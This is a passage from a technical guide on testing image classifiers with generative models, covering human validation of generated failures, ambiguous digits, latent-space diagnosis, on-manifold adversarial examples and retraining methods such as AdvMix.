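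Even after this filter, people confirmed only 86.3% to 91.6% of the reported failures in which only the image had changed. That is lower than the filter's 95.4% precision partly because bad variants are more likely to end up among the failures, as in the *DILLEMA* example. The automatic check also marked correct answers as wrong when they were worded differently, which explains some of the difference. An image classifier with fixed labels avoids this wording problem.

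A validator can also be trained on labels from the tester's own judges. *Test Input Validation for Vision-based DL Systems* (2025) combines human labels with 13 measures of how much a test image differs from its original. Measures based on pixels and measures based on a network's features were both useful, and they mostly did not duplicate each other. Because the validator needs an original image for comparison, it suits searches that start from seeds better than searches that start from random codes.

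For now, automatic judges are good enough to decide which candidates people should look at first. They should not be given the classifier's prediction, and their verdicts should not be included in a failure count until people have labelled a few hundred images from the same tool.

### Images with two right answers

Some images are hard to label even when people are asked carefully. In *Generating and Detecting True Ambiguity*, Weiss, García Gómez and Tonella (2022) call an image x truly ambiguous if P(c | x) > 0 for more than one class c. Here P(c | x) is the probability that c is the correct label, not the probability the classifier assigns to it. If one writer's 4 can look identical to another writer's 9, no classifier can always label that image correctly.

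A classifier's decision boundary depends on how that classifier was trained, so an image on the boundary may be ambiguous, a clear 4, or a meaningless smudge. Weiss and colleagues took the 300 MNIST test images on which a classifier was most uncertain and found only 18 that looked potentially ambiguous. The rest were malformed or were ordinary digits that were hard for the classifier. So uncertainty on real digits is usually due to a flaw in the classifier. This conclusion does not apply to a search that mixes the codes of two digits, because it makes halfway images that seldom occur in the test set.

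Weiss and colleagues deliberately generated ambiguous images to test how classifiers handle them. They trained autoencoders on two classes at a time, forced the codes into two separate clusters, and decoded points from the space between the clusters. Classifiers trained on ordinary MNIST digits gave these images the more probable label 42% of the time. Adding 20,000 ambiguous digits to the training set raised this only to 53%, but the right label was among the top two 98% of the time, up from 64%. The classifiers had learned to identify the two plausible digits, but the images contained little information to favor one over the other. A network assigned the label probabilities, so they don't directly measure what people see.

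Judges should be free to tick more than one class. Suppose seven of ten people read an image as a 4 and three read it as a 9. If the classifier labels it 9, the label matches a reading that many people share, and the image should not count as a failure. If the classifier labels it 1, it is wrong on either reading. A classifier that gives 9 a probability of 99% is overconfident, and the tester should report that separately.

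A small panel of judges will miss many ambiguous images. If 30% of people would read a digit as a 9 and the rest as a 4, two judges will both call it a 4 in 49% of cases, three judges will all do so in 34%, and ten in 3%. Candidates from a boundary search that pass the first round are worth showing to more people.

### Real images with the same feature

People can confirm that a generated image is a clear 7 with a long crossbar, but not that the crossbar caused the error. The generator may have left a faint texture that misled the classifier. Researchers still need to find or make real images of 7s with long crossbars and see whether the classifier fails on them too.

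Existing data are the easiest source of real images, such as the web photographs that Wiles and colleagues used for crayfish in nets and flies on flowers. For handwriting, the tester can ask people to write the digits. If 100 people each write one plain 7 and one crossed 7 with the same pen, most differences in style, ink and scanning cancel out. Suppose the classifier misreads only the crossed 7 for nine people and only the plain 7 for one person. If the crossbar made no difference, a split at least this lopsided towards the crossed 7 would occur about 1% of the time. The scans must be cropped and centred in the same way as the training images, or both kinds of 7 may fail for an unrelated reason.

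The comparison with plain sevens is essential because the new images may be harder to classify in general. The sample must also be large enough. If crossbars raise the error rate to 20%, the chance of finding no errors in 30 crossed sevens is about 0.1%. If they raise it only to 5%, the chance is 21%, so 30 correct answers would not show whether crossbars cause errors.

A failure that doesn't appear on real images may depend on the generator's artefacts, or the tester may have named the wrong feature. Testing the same real images with other features of the failing images added, such as thick strokes, can show which explanation is right. If nobody can find or make a real image with the feature, the failure may still meet the definition of a genuine one, but it is weak evidence of how the classifier will perform in use.

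### What a report of failures should state

- The number of seeds, the number whose reconstructions were already misclassified, and the rule that ended the search.

- The number of candidates, how many of them people judged, and whether those were all of them or a random sample.

- The exact question and answer options, what the judges could see, how many judged each image, and their agreement with and without the correction for chance.

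- Separate counts of confirmed failures, images that had changed class, ambiguous images, images that were not legitimate, and images on which the judges never agreed.

- For any automatic filter, its error rates on human-labelled images from both the accepted and the rejected group.

- The failure rates on real images with and without the suspected feature, and how the tester obtained those images.

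- The images themselves, each with its seed and the seed's reconstruction, so that others can disagree with the labels.

Here is how the counts might look, with invented numbers. Of 500 seeds, 52 failed on reconstruction, and a search from the other 448 produced 430 candidates. People judged a random 200 of these and confirmed 78 as failures. Of the rest, 70 had changed class, 22 were ambiguous, 18 were not digits, and 12 could not be settled. The confirmed share is 39%, which suggests about 168 failures among the 430 candidates.

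## Diagnosing the failures and retraining the classifier

To know what to fix, developers with 78 confirmed failures still need to find out what the images have in common and why the classifier gets such images wrong.

### Clustering failures by their codes

Each generated image comes with the code that produced it, so a program can group similar failures by finding codes that are close together. *Generating Latent Space-Aware Test Cases for Neural Networks using Gradient-Based Search* (Speth, Jasper and colleagues, 2025) tries this on classifiers of German traffic signs. Its conditional VAE has 16 latent coordinates and takes the type of sign as a separate input, so the code mostly describes properties that any sign can have, such as brightness, blur and size.

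Their search drew a code with each coordinate between −1 and 1, then followed the classifier's gradient for 20 steps, moving no coordinate by more than 0.5. The table compares the results with unmodified random codes.

| Classifier | Misclassified, random codes | Misclassified, after the search |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic signs, convolutional network | 7.8% | 75.9% |
| Traffic signs, spatial transformer network | 1.7% | 44.2% |
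| MNIST, convolutional network | 0.21% | 14.7% |
| MNIST, SpinalNet | 0.32% | 23.9% |

Speth and colleagues report no human check of these images, so the percentages count candidate failures. The differences between signs are still a useful first clue. On the convolutional network, the search succeeded for 99.9% of "bicycles crossing" signs, which had 270 training images, but for only 2.6% of "no entry" signs, which had 1,110. The search tended to succeed more often for signs with few training images, with some exceptions.

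To find narrower faults, they used HDBSCAN to cluster the codes of images for which the classifier gave the true class a low probability. This algorithm forms clusters where the codes are dense and leaves isolated codes unclustered. It doesn't require the number of clusters in advance.

They tested the method on a fault they had planted. Before training a new classifier, they mislabeled images that were bright around the edges, with a higher probability for brighter edges. In one version, this affected 10% of the training images and reduced test accuracy from 89.1% to 80.8%. They then averaged the codes of random bright-edged images to find where the fault should appear in the latent space.

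For the "no passing" sign, the original classifier's failures formed three clusters, all more than 1.09 from that reference point (measured by the coordinate that differed most). The faulty classifier had a cluster of 385 codes only 0.41 away, and the cluster's centre decoded to a sign with bright surroundings.

This was a fairly easy test. Speth and colleagues chose brightness partly because the VAE already encoded it, and clustering can't reveal a feature that is missing from the codes. Bright edges were also common. In a version of the experiment with more wrong labels, about 1,000 of 2,000 random "no passing" signs were already bright enough to match the fault, and the search raised this to about 1,200. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, the VAE's images were too blurred to test a classifier.

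A tester should therefore compare how common a cluster's feature is among the failures with how common it is among all generated images. Suppose the classifier fails on 8% of random images, and 60% of those failures have bright edges. If half of all the images have bright edges, the failure rate is 9.6% with them and 6.4% without, a minor difference. If only a tenth have them, the rates are 48% and 3.6%. A tester can measure both rates by drawing new random codes inside and outside the cluster's region.

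To look for the cause, the tester can then encode the training set and examine the real images whose codes lie near the cluster. If these images are mislabeled, as in the planted fault, the developers should correct the labels. If there are hardly any such images, they should collect more. If there are plenty and their labels are correct, the cause is more likely to be the network or how it was trained.

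### Directions along which accuracy falls

Le Coz, Herbin and Adjed (2022), in *Leveraging generative models to characterize the failure conditions of image classifiers*, looked for changes to an image that make a classifier fail. They blurred half of the MNIST digits and added noise to them, then trained a StyleGAN2 and a classifier on the result. The classifier was 97% accurate. StyleGAN2 converts each code into a long list of numbers, called style channels, that directly control the generator's layers. Changing one channel often changes only one visible property of the image.

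Let s be the list of style channels, G the generator and C_y the classifier's output for the true class y. Le Coz and colleagues scored channel j by its average gradient over many images:

score_j = average of ∂C_y(G(s))/∂s_j

They then started from the average digit of a class and changed one high-scoring channel until the probability of the true class fell to 0.5. For one digit, they showed the effects of the ten leading channels. Three added noise, three distorted the shape, three hid part of the digit and one made it fainter.

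Some of these directions change the class of the image. Changing the leading channels for a 3 tended to turn the image into an 8, a 1 or a 5, so the classifier may have been right to change its answer. For a 4, the changes mostly added noise or bent the strokes. These differences are easy to see in the printed images, but a ranking by gradient alone would not show them.

The average gradient can also miss a fault. If a classifier has trouble with both very thick and very thin digits, extra thickness lowers its score on the thick ones and raises it on the thin ones, so the average may be close to zero. Averaging the gradient's absolute value avoids this. Multiplying by the channel's standard deviation also makes sense, since a steep gradient matters little if the channel hardly varies.

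The same channels can be used to compare classifiers. Le Coz and colleagues measured how accuracy fell as images moved away from the centre of the correctly classified ones. It fell faster for a classifier trained on clean digits than for one trained on corrupted digits. The classifier trained on corrupted digits had more trouble with 3s and 9s than with 0s and 7s. The trend was clearest when they measured distance using about 100 leading channels. When they used most or all of the channels, accuracy no longer fell steadily.

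### Changing one feature at a time

A classifier can be accurate and still rely on a spurious cue, a feature that often accompanies a class without defining it. A detector of eyeglasses might partly rely on clothing, for instance. DETECT, a tool presented in *Feature-Aware Test Generation for Deep Learning Models* in January 2026, looks for such cues by changing one StyleGAN2 channel at a time:

1. Generate a face and use gradients to select the channels that affect the classifier's score most.
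2. Change each selected channel by a fixed amount, in the direction that should lower the classifier's confidence.
3. Keep the channel if the score falls by more than 40%.
4. Show a vision-language model the original face, the changed face and a map of the difference, and ask whether the change concerns glasses.
5. Repeat this for several faces and take the majority answer. If the change is irrelevant to glasses, the cue is spurious.

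The tool compared two classifiers that detect glasses in CelebA face images. One was a ResNet-50 with every layer trained for the task. The other, SWAG, was a vision transformer with a frozen pretrained backbone and a small classifier trained on top.

| | ResNet-50 | SWAG |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on real test images | 99.70% | 99.17% |
| Influential changes analysed | 415 | 168 |
| Relevant to glasses | 329 | 55 |
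| Irrelevant to glasses | 86 | 113 |
| Share of influential channels that were relevant | 65% | 41% |

The two detectors have nearly the same accuracy, but two-thirds of the analysed changes that affected SWAG's output were unrelated to glasses, compared with a fifth for the ResNet. SWAG's spurious cues were mostly lighting, exposure and face width, while the ResNet's included eyebrow height and clothing.

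The comparison included only channels that affected more than one face, which excluded 356 of SWAG's 524 influential changes but only 133 of the ResNet's 548. The remaining third of SWAG's changes may not be typical of SWAG.

An influential change also doesn't necessarily cause an error. The 40% threshold applies to the logit, the score that is converted to a probability. If the logit falls from 10 to 6, the probability of glasses falls from 99.995% to 99.75%, and the classifier's answer stays the same. DETECT is therefore better for suggesting what to test on real photographs than for estimating how often a cue causes failures.

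### Are these failures ordinary generalisation errors?

A generalisation error is a mistake on new data of the same kind as the training data, and the usual remedy is more or better training data. In *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018) argued that failures found through a generative model are generalisation errors. They assume that real images lie on a *manifold*, a thin surface in the space of all pixel arrays. A search through a good generator's latent space stays close to this surface.

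They tested the argument on FONTS, a dataset they built from the letters A to J in 1,000 typefaces, with random shifts, shears, rotations and changes of size. A known program draws these letters, so the manifold is known exactly. For EMNIST, FashionMNIST and CelebA, they approximated it by training a VAE-GAN, which adds a GAN's discriminator to a VAE, for each class. The argument has four parts:

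1. *Pixel attacks leave the manifold.* A well-trained classifier has a low and nearly constant loss along the manifold. The loss therefore rises fastest at a right angle to it. On FONTS, Stutz and colleagues changed pixels until the classifier failed, then looked for the nearest image on the manifold. They almost always got the original image back, so the attack had moved straight off the surface.

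2. *There are also errors on the manifold.* Small changes to the code produced misclassified images too, though these were much harder to find. On EMNIST, one such change removed the tail of an 8. To count, an image must still be more likely to belong to its original class than to any other.

3. *Errors on the manifold are generalisation errors.* Since these images belong to the data distribution, a test set could contain them. Stutz and colleagues trained classifiers on between 250 and 40,000 images. With more training images, the test error and the success rate of the latent search fell together, closely on FONTS and EMNIST and less closely on FashionMNIST.

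4. *Resistance to pixel attacks is a separate property.* On FONTS, the success rate of pixel attacks hardly changed as extra training data reduced the test error. The exception was classifiers trained on attacked images.

If this is right, developers can treat a confirmed failure much like an error on the test set. The weak point is the third part, because an image that could appear in a test set may be so improbable that it almost never does. Test error is an average over the distribution, whereas a search looks for the worst case.

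*The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (Gilmer, Metz and colleagues, 2018), first known as *Adversarial Spheres*, trains a classifier to decide which of two concentric spheres a point lies on, in 500 dimensions. The spheres have radii 1 and 1.3, so the manifold and the true labels are known exactly. After training on 50 million points, the network made no errors on 20 million random points, which puts its error rate below about 1.5 in ten million with 95% confidence.

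A gradient search that stayed on the spheres still found errors. On average, the nearest one was 0.18 from a random point on the inner sphere, whereas the two closest of 10,000 random points were 1.25 apart. Gilmer and colleagues also proved that the average distance to the nearest error can't be much more than

Φ⁻¹(1 − μ)/√n

where μ is the share of the inner sphere that the classifier gets wrong, n is the number of dimensions and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse normal function used earlier. With n = 500, this is 0.10 for an error rate of 1% and 0.23 for one in ten million. Making errors 100,000 times rarer only slightly more than doubles the distance to them.

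So a search may find a genuine failure near almost every seed even if the classifier practically never fails on random inputs. These failures are generalisation errors, but repairing them would not measurably improve accuracy on random inputs. More data can still remove them. A simpler network learned this task perfectly from unlimited training points, but when trained on a million it still made errors, which 20 million random tests did not reveal. It is unknown whether distributions of real images behave like these spheres.

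*When adversarial examples are excusable* (Kindermans and Staats, 2022) tested the argument on a harder task with a known manifold. The classifier had to decide whether a drawn curve crosses itself. A program drew the curves from latent codes and recomputed the true label after every change. After training on 66 million images, the classifier was 98.75% accurate on ordinary test images. The most effective latent attack reduced its accuracy to 94.8%, while a barely visible pixel attack reduced it to 12.86%.

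The latent attack raised the error rate from 1.25% to 5.2%. The errors it found tended to be hard cases, closer than usual to the true boundary between crossing and not crossing. Larger changes to the code weren't always more effective, because they often changed the true label or made the curve easier to classify. This supports Stutz and colleagues, but few developers have 66 million correctly labelled images.

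An exact manifold is rarely available. Stutz and colleagues' VAE-GANs produced some malformed letters, and most of the misclassified faces they made on CelebA were not very realistic. They blame poor approximation for the weaker relationship on FashionMNIST. *Understanding Adversarial Robustness Against On-manifold Adversarial Examples* (2022) found that attacks using approximate manifolds succeeded more often than ordinary pixel attacks, the reverse of Kindermans and Staats's result. The two results need not conflict, because an approximate manifold can include malformed images and images that have changed class, and a limit on changes to a code isn't comparable with a limit on changes to pixels.

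For a learned generator, then, the claim that its failures are ordinary errors depends on the earlier checks with human judges and real images.

### Adding the failures to the training set

The simplest repair is to add the confirmed failures to the training set with their correct labels and train the classifier further. In the earlier invented example, 35% of the 430 candidates had changed class, so adding them all with their seeds' labels would put about 150 wrong labels into the training set, many on images near the border between two digits.

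DETECT recently measured this kind of repair by retraining only the ResNet-50's final layer. The training set was 80% original CelebA images and 20% generated ones. A vision-language model relabelled the generated images in which glasses might have appeared or disappeared, and those with irrelevant changes kept their original labels.

| Test images | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
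| Real CelebA images | 99.7% | 99.7% |
| Held-out generated images | 93.5% | 100% |

Retraining did not visibly reduce ordinary accuracy, but there is no evidence here that it helped on real photographs. The real test set couldn't have shown much improvement, because an accuracy of 99.7% on about 20,000 images leaves only about 60 errors, and rounding could hide a change of up to 20 errors.

The perfect score on generated images is weak evidence too, because the held-out images came from the same generator and automatic labeller as the training images. They were also a random 20% of the changed images, so different versions of one face may be in both sets. Keeping all versions of each face in the same set would have been a stricter test.

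### Training on the worst codes

Adversarial training in latent space builds the search into training. For each training image with code z and label y, it looks for the change ζ that raises the loss most, then trains the classifier on the result:

minimise the sum over training images of max L(f(g(z + ζ)), y), with every coordinate of ζ between −η and η

Here f is the classifier, g the generator for the image's class, L the loss and η the limit on the change. Stutz and colleagues found that this considerably reduced test error on FONTS, especially with few training images. The benefit was smaller but still clear on EMNIST, and largely disappeared on FashionMNIST and CelebA, where the VAE-GANs were less accurate.

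Shifts, rotations and other known transformations of the real images, chosen to raise the loss, restored the benefit on EMNIST and FashionMNIST. They also worked better than random ones. For developers who already know which changes their classifier must tolerate, using them is simpler than training a generator.

*Achieving Robustness in the Wild via Adversarial Mixing with Disentangled Representations* (Gowal, Qin and colleagues, 2019) introduces AdvMix, which allows larger changes but restricts them to part of a StyleGAN code. AdvMix splits the code into a part that may affect the label and a part that should not. It keeps the first part and replaces the second with one from another random image, then adjusts the replacement by gradient search to raise the loss. For faces, the replaced part controls fine style, such as colour and skin tone. A comparison method, random mixing, makes the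 same replacement without the search.

An experiment with coloured digits shows when AdvMix's search is worth the extra computation. Colour strongly predicted the digit in the training set but was random in the test set. When the generator was trained on a balanced mix of red, green and blue digits, test accuracy was 88.6% with random mixing and 85.1% with AdvMix. When 99.9% of the generator's training digits were red, accuracy fell to 53.6% with random mixing but was still 85.0% with AdvMix. Random mixing seldom produced the rare colours, whereas AdvMix searched for them.

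They then trained classifiers for four attributes of CelebA faces and tested them on real photographs. They named only the smiling attribute because the other three have sensitive connotations.

| Training method | Attribute 1 | Smiling | Attribute 3 | Attribute 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 96.49% | 90.22% | 83.52% | 78.05% |
| Pixel attacks up to 4/255 | 95.34% | 91.11% | 81.43% | 76.61% |
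| Pixel attacks up to 8/255 | 95.22% | 89.29% | 79.46% | 74.39% |
| Random mixing | 96.70% | 90.36% | 84.49% | 76.41% |
| AdvMix | 97.56% | 92.29% | 85.65% | 79.47% |

AdvMix had the highest accuracy on all four and reduced the error rate for smiling by about a fifth. This result is better evidence than DETECT's repair because the test images are real. The gains of one to two percentage points are too large to be explained by the choice of test images, but the table doesn't show how much accuracy varies between training runs.

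The method depends on knowing which part of the code can change without changing the correct label. Changing the fine style of a face is safe for a smile detector, but it would often make the label wrong for a hair colour classifier. Training on those images would teach the classifier to ignore hair colour.

None of this reliably protects a classifier against small pixel changes. Stutz and colleagues combined pixel and latent adversarial training and found that the latent part improved ordinary accuracy but reduced resistance to pixel attacks. Training on pixel attacks alone needed 1.5 to 2 times as much data to reach normal accuracy on FONTS. *Adversarial robustness for latent models* (2021) describes dual manifold adversarial training, which also changes both codes and pixels to cover a broader range of attacks. If security matters, developers should measure resistance to pixel attacks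 before and after the repair.

### Checking that the repair worked

The retrained classifier may have learned to recognise traces of the generator instead of the digits. Suppose all the added images are 4s that it used to label as 9s, and all have the same faint texture left by the decoder. Labelling anything with that texture as a 4 would then reduce the training loss. New images from the same generator would share the texture, so the classifier would label them correctly but be no better at classifying real 4s. Adding generated images of every class, including 9s and images the classifier already gets right, makes this shortcut less useful.

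An ordinary test set may not show whether a repair has worked. If crossed sevens are 0.5% of all digits and retraining reduces their error rate from 20% to 5%, overall accuracy rises by only 0.075 percentage points, or seven or eight images in 10,000. In a test set of 400 real crossed sevens, the same repair would reduce the errors from about 80 to 20.

Developers should also train two comparison classifiers for the same number of extra steps, one on the original images alone and one with randomly generated images added. Without them, a gain may be due to the extra training or to having more varied images, and the search may have contributed nothing. All three classifiers should then take the same tests:

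- the real test set, with accuracy for each class, since fixing the 4s may have made the 9s worse;

- real images with the feature that the diagnosis identified, kept out of both training and the diagnosis;

- a new search against each classifier from new seeds, with the same budget and human checks, and preferably with a different type of generator.

Testing the retrained classifier on the old failures can't replace a new search, because the classifier may have memorised them. If the new search finds as many confirmed failures as before but none involve crossed sevens, the retraining has probably fixed that fault, and the new failures need their own diagnosis.
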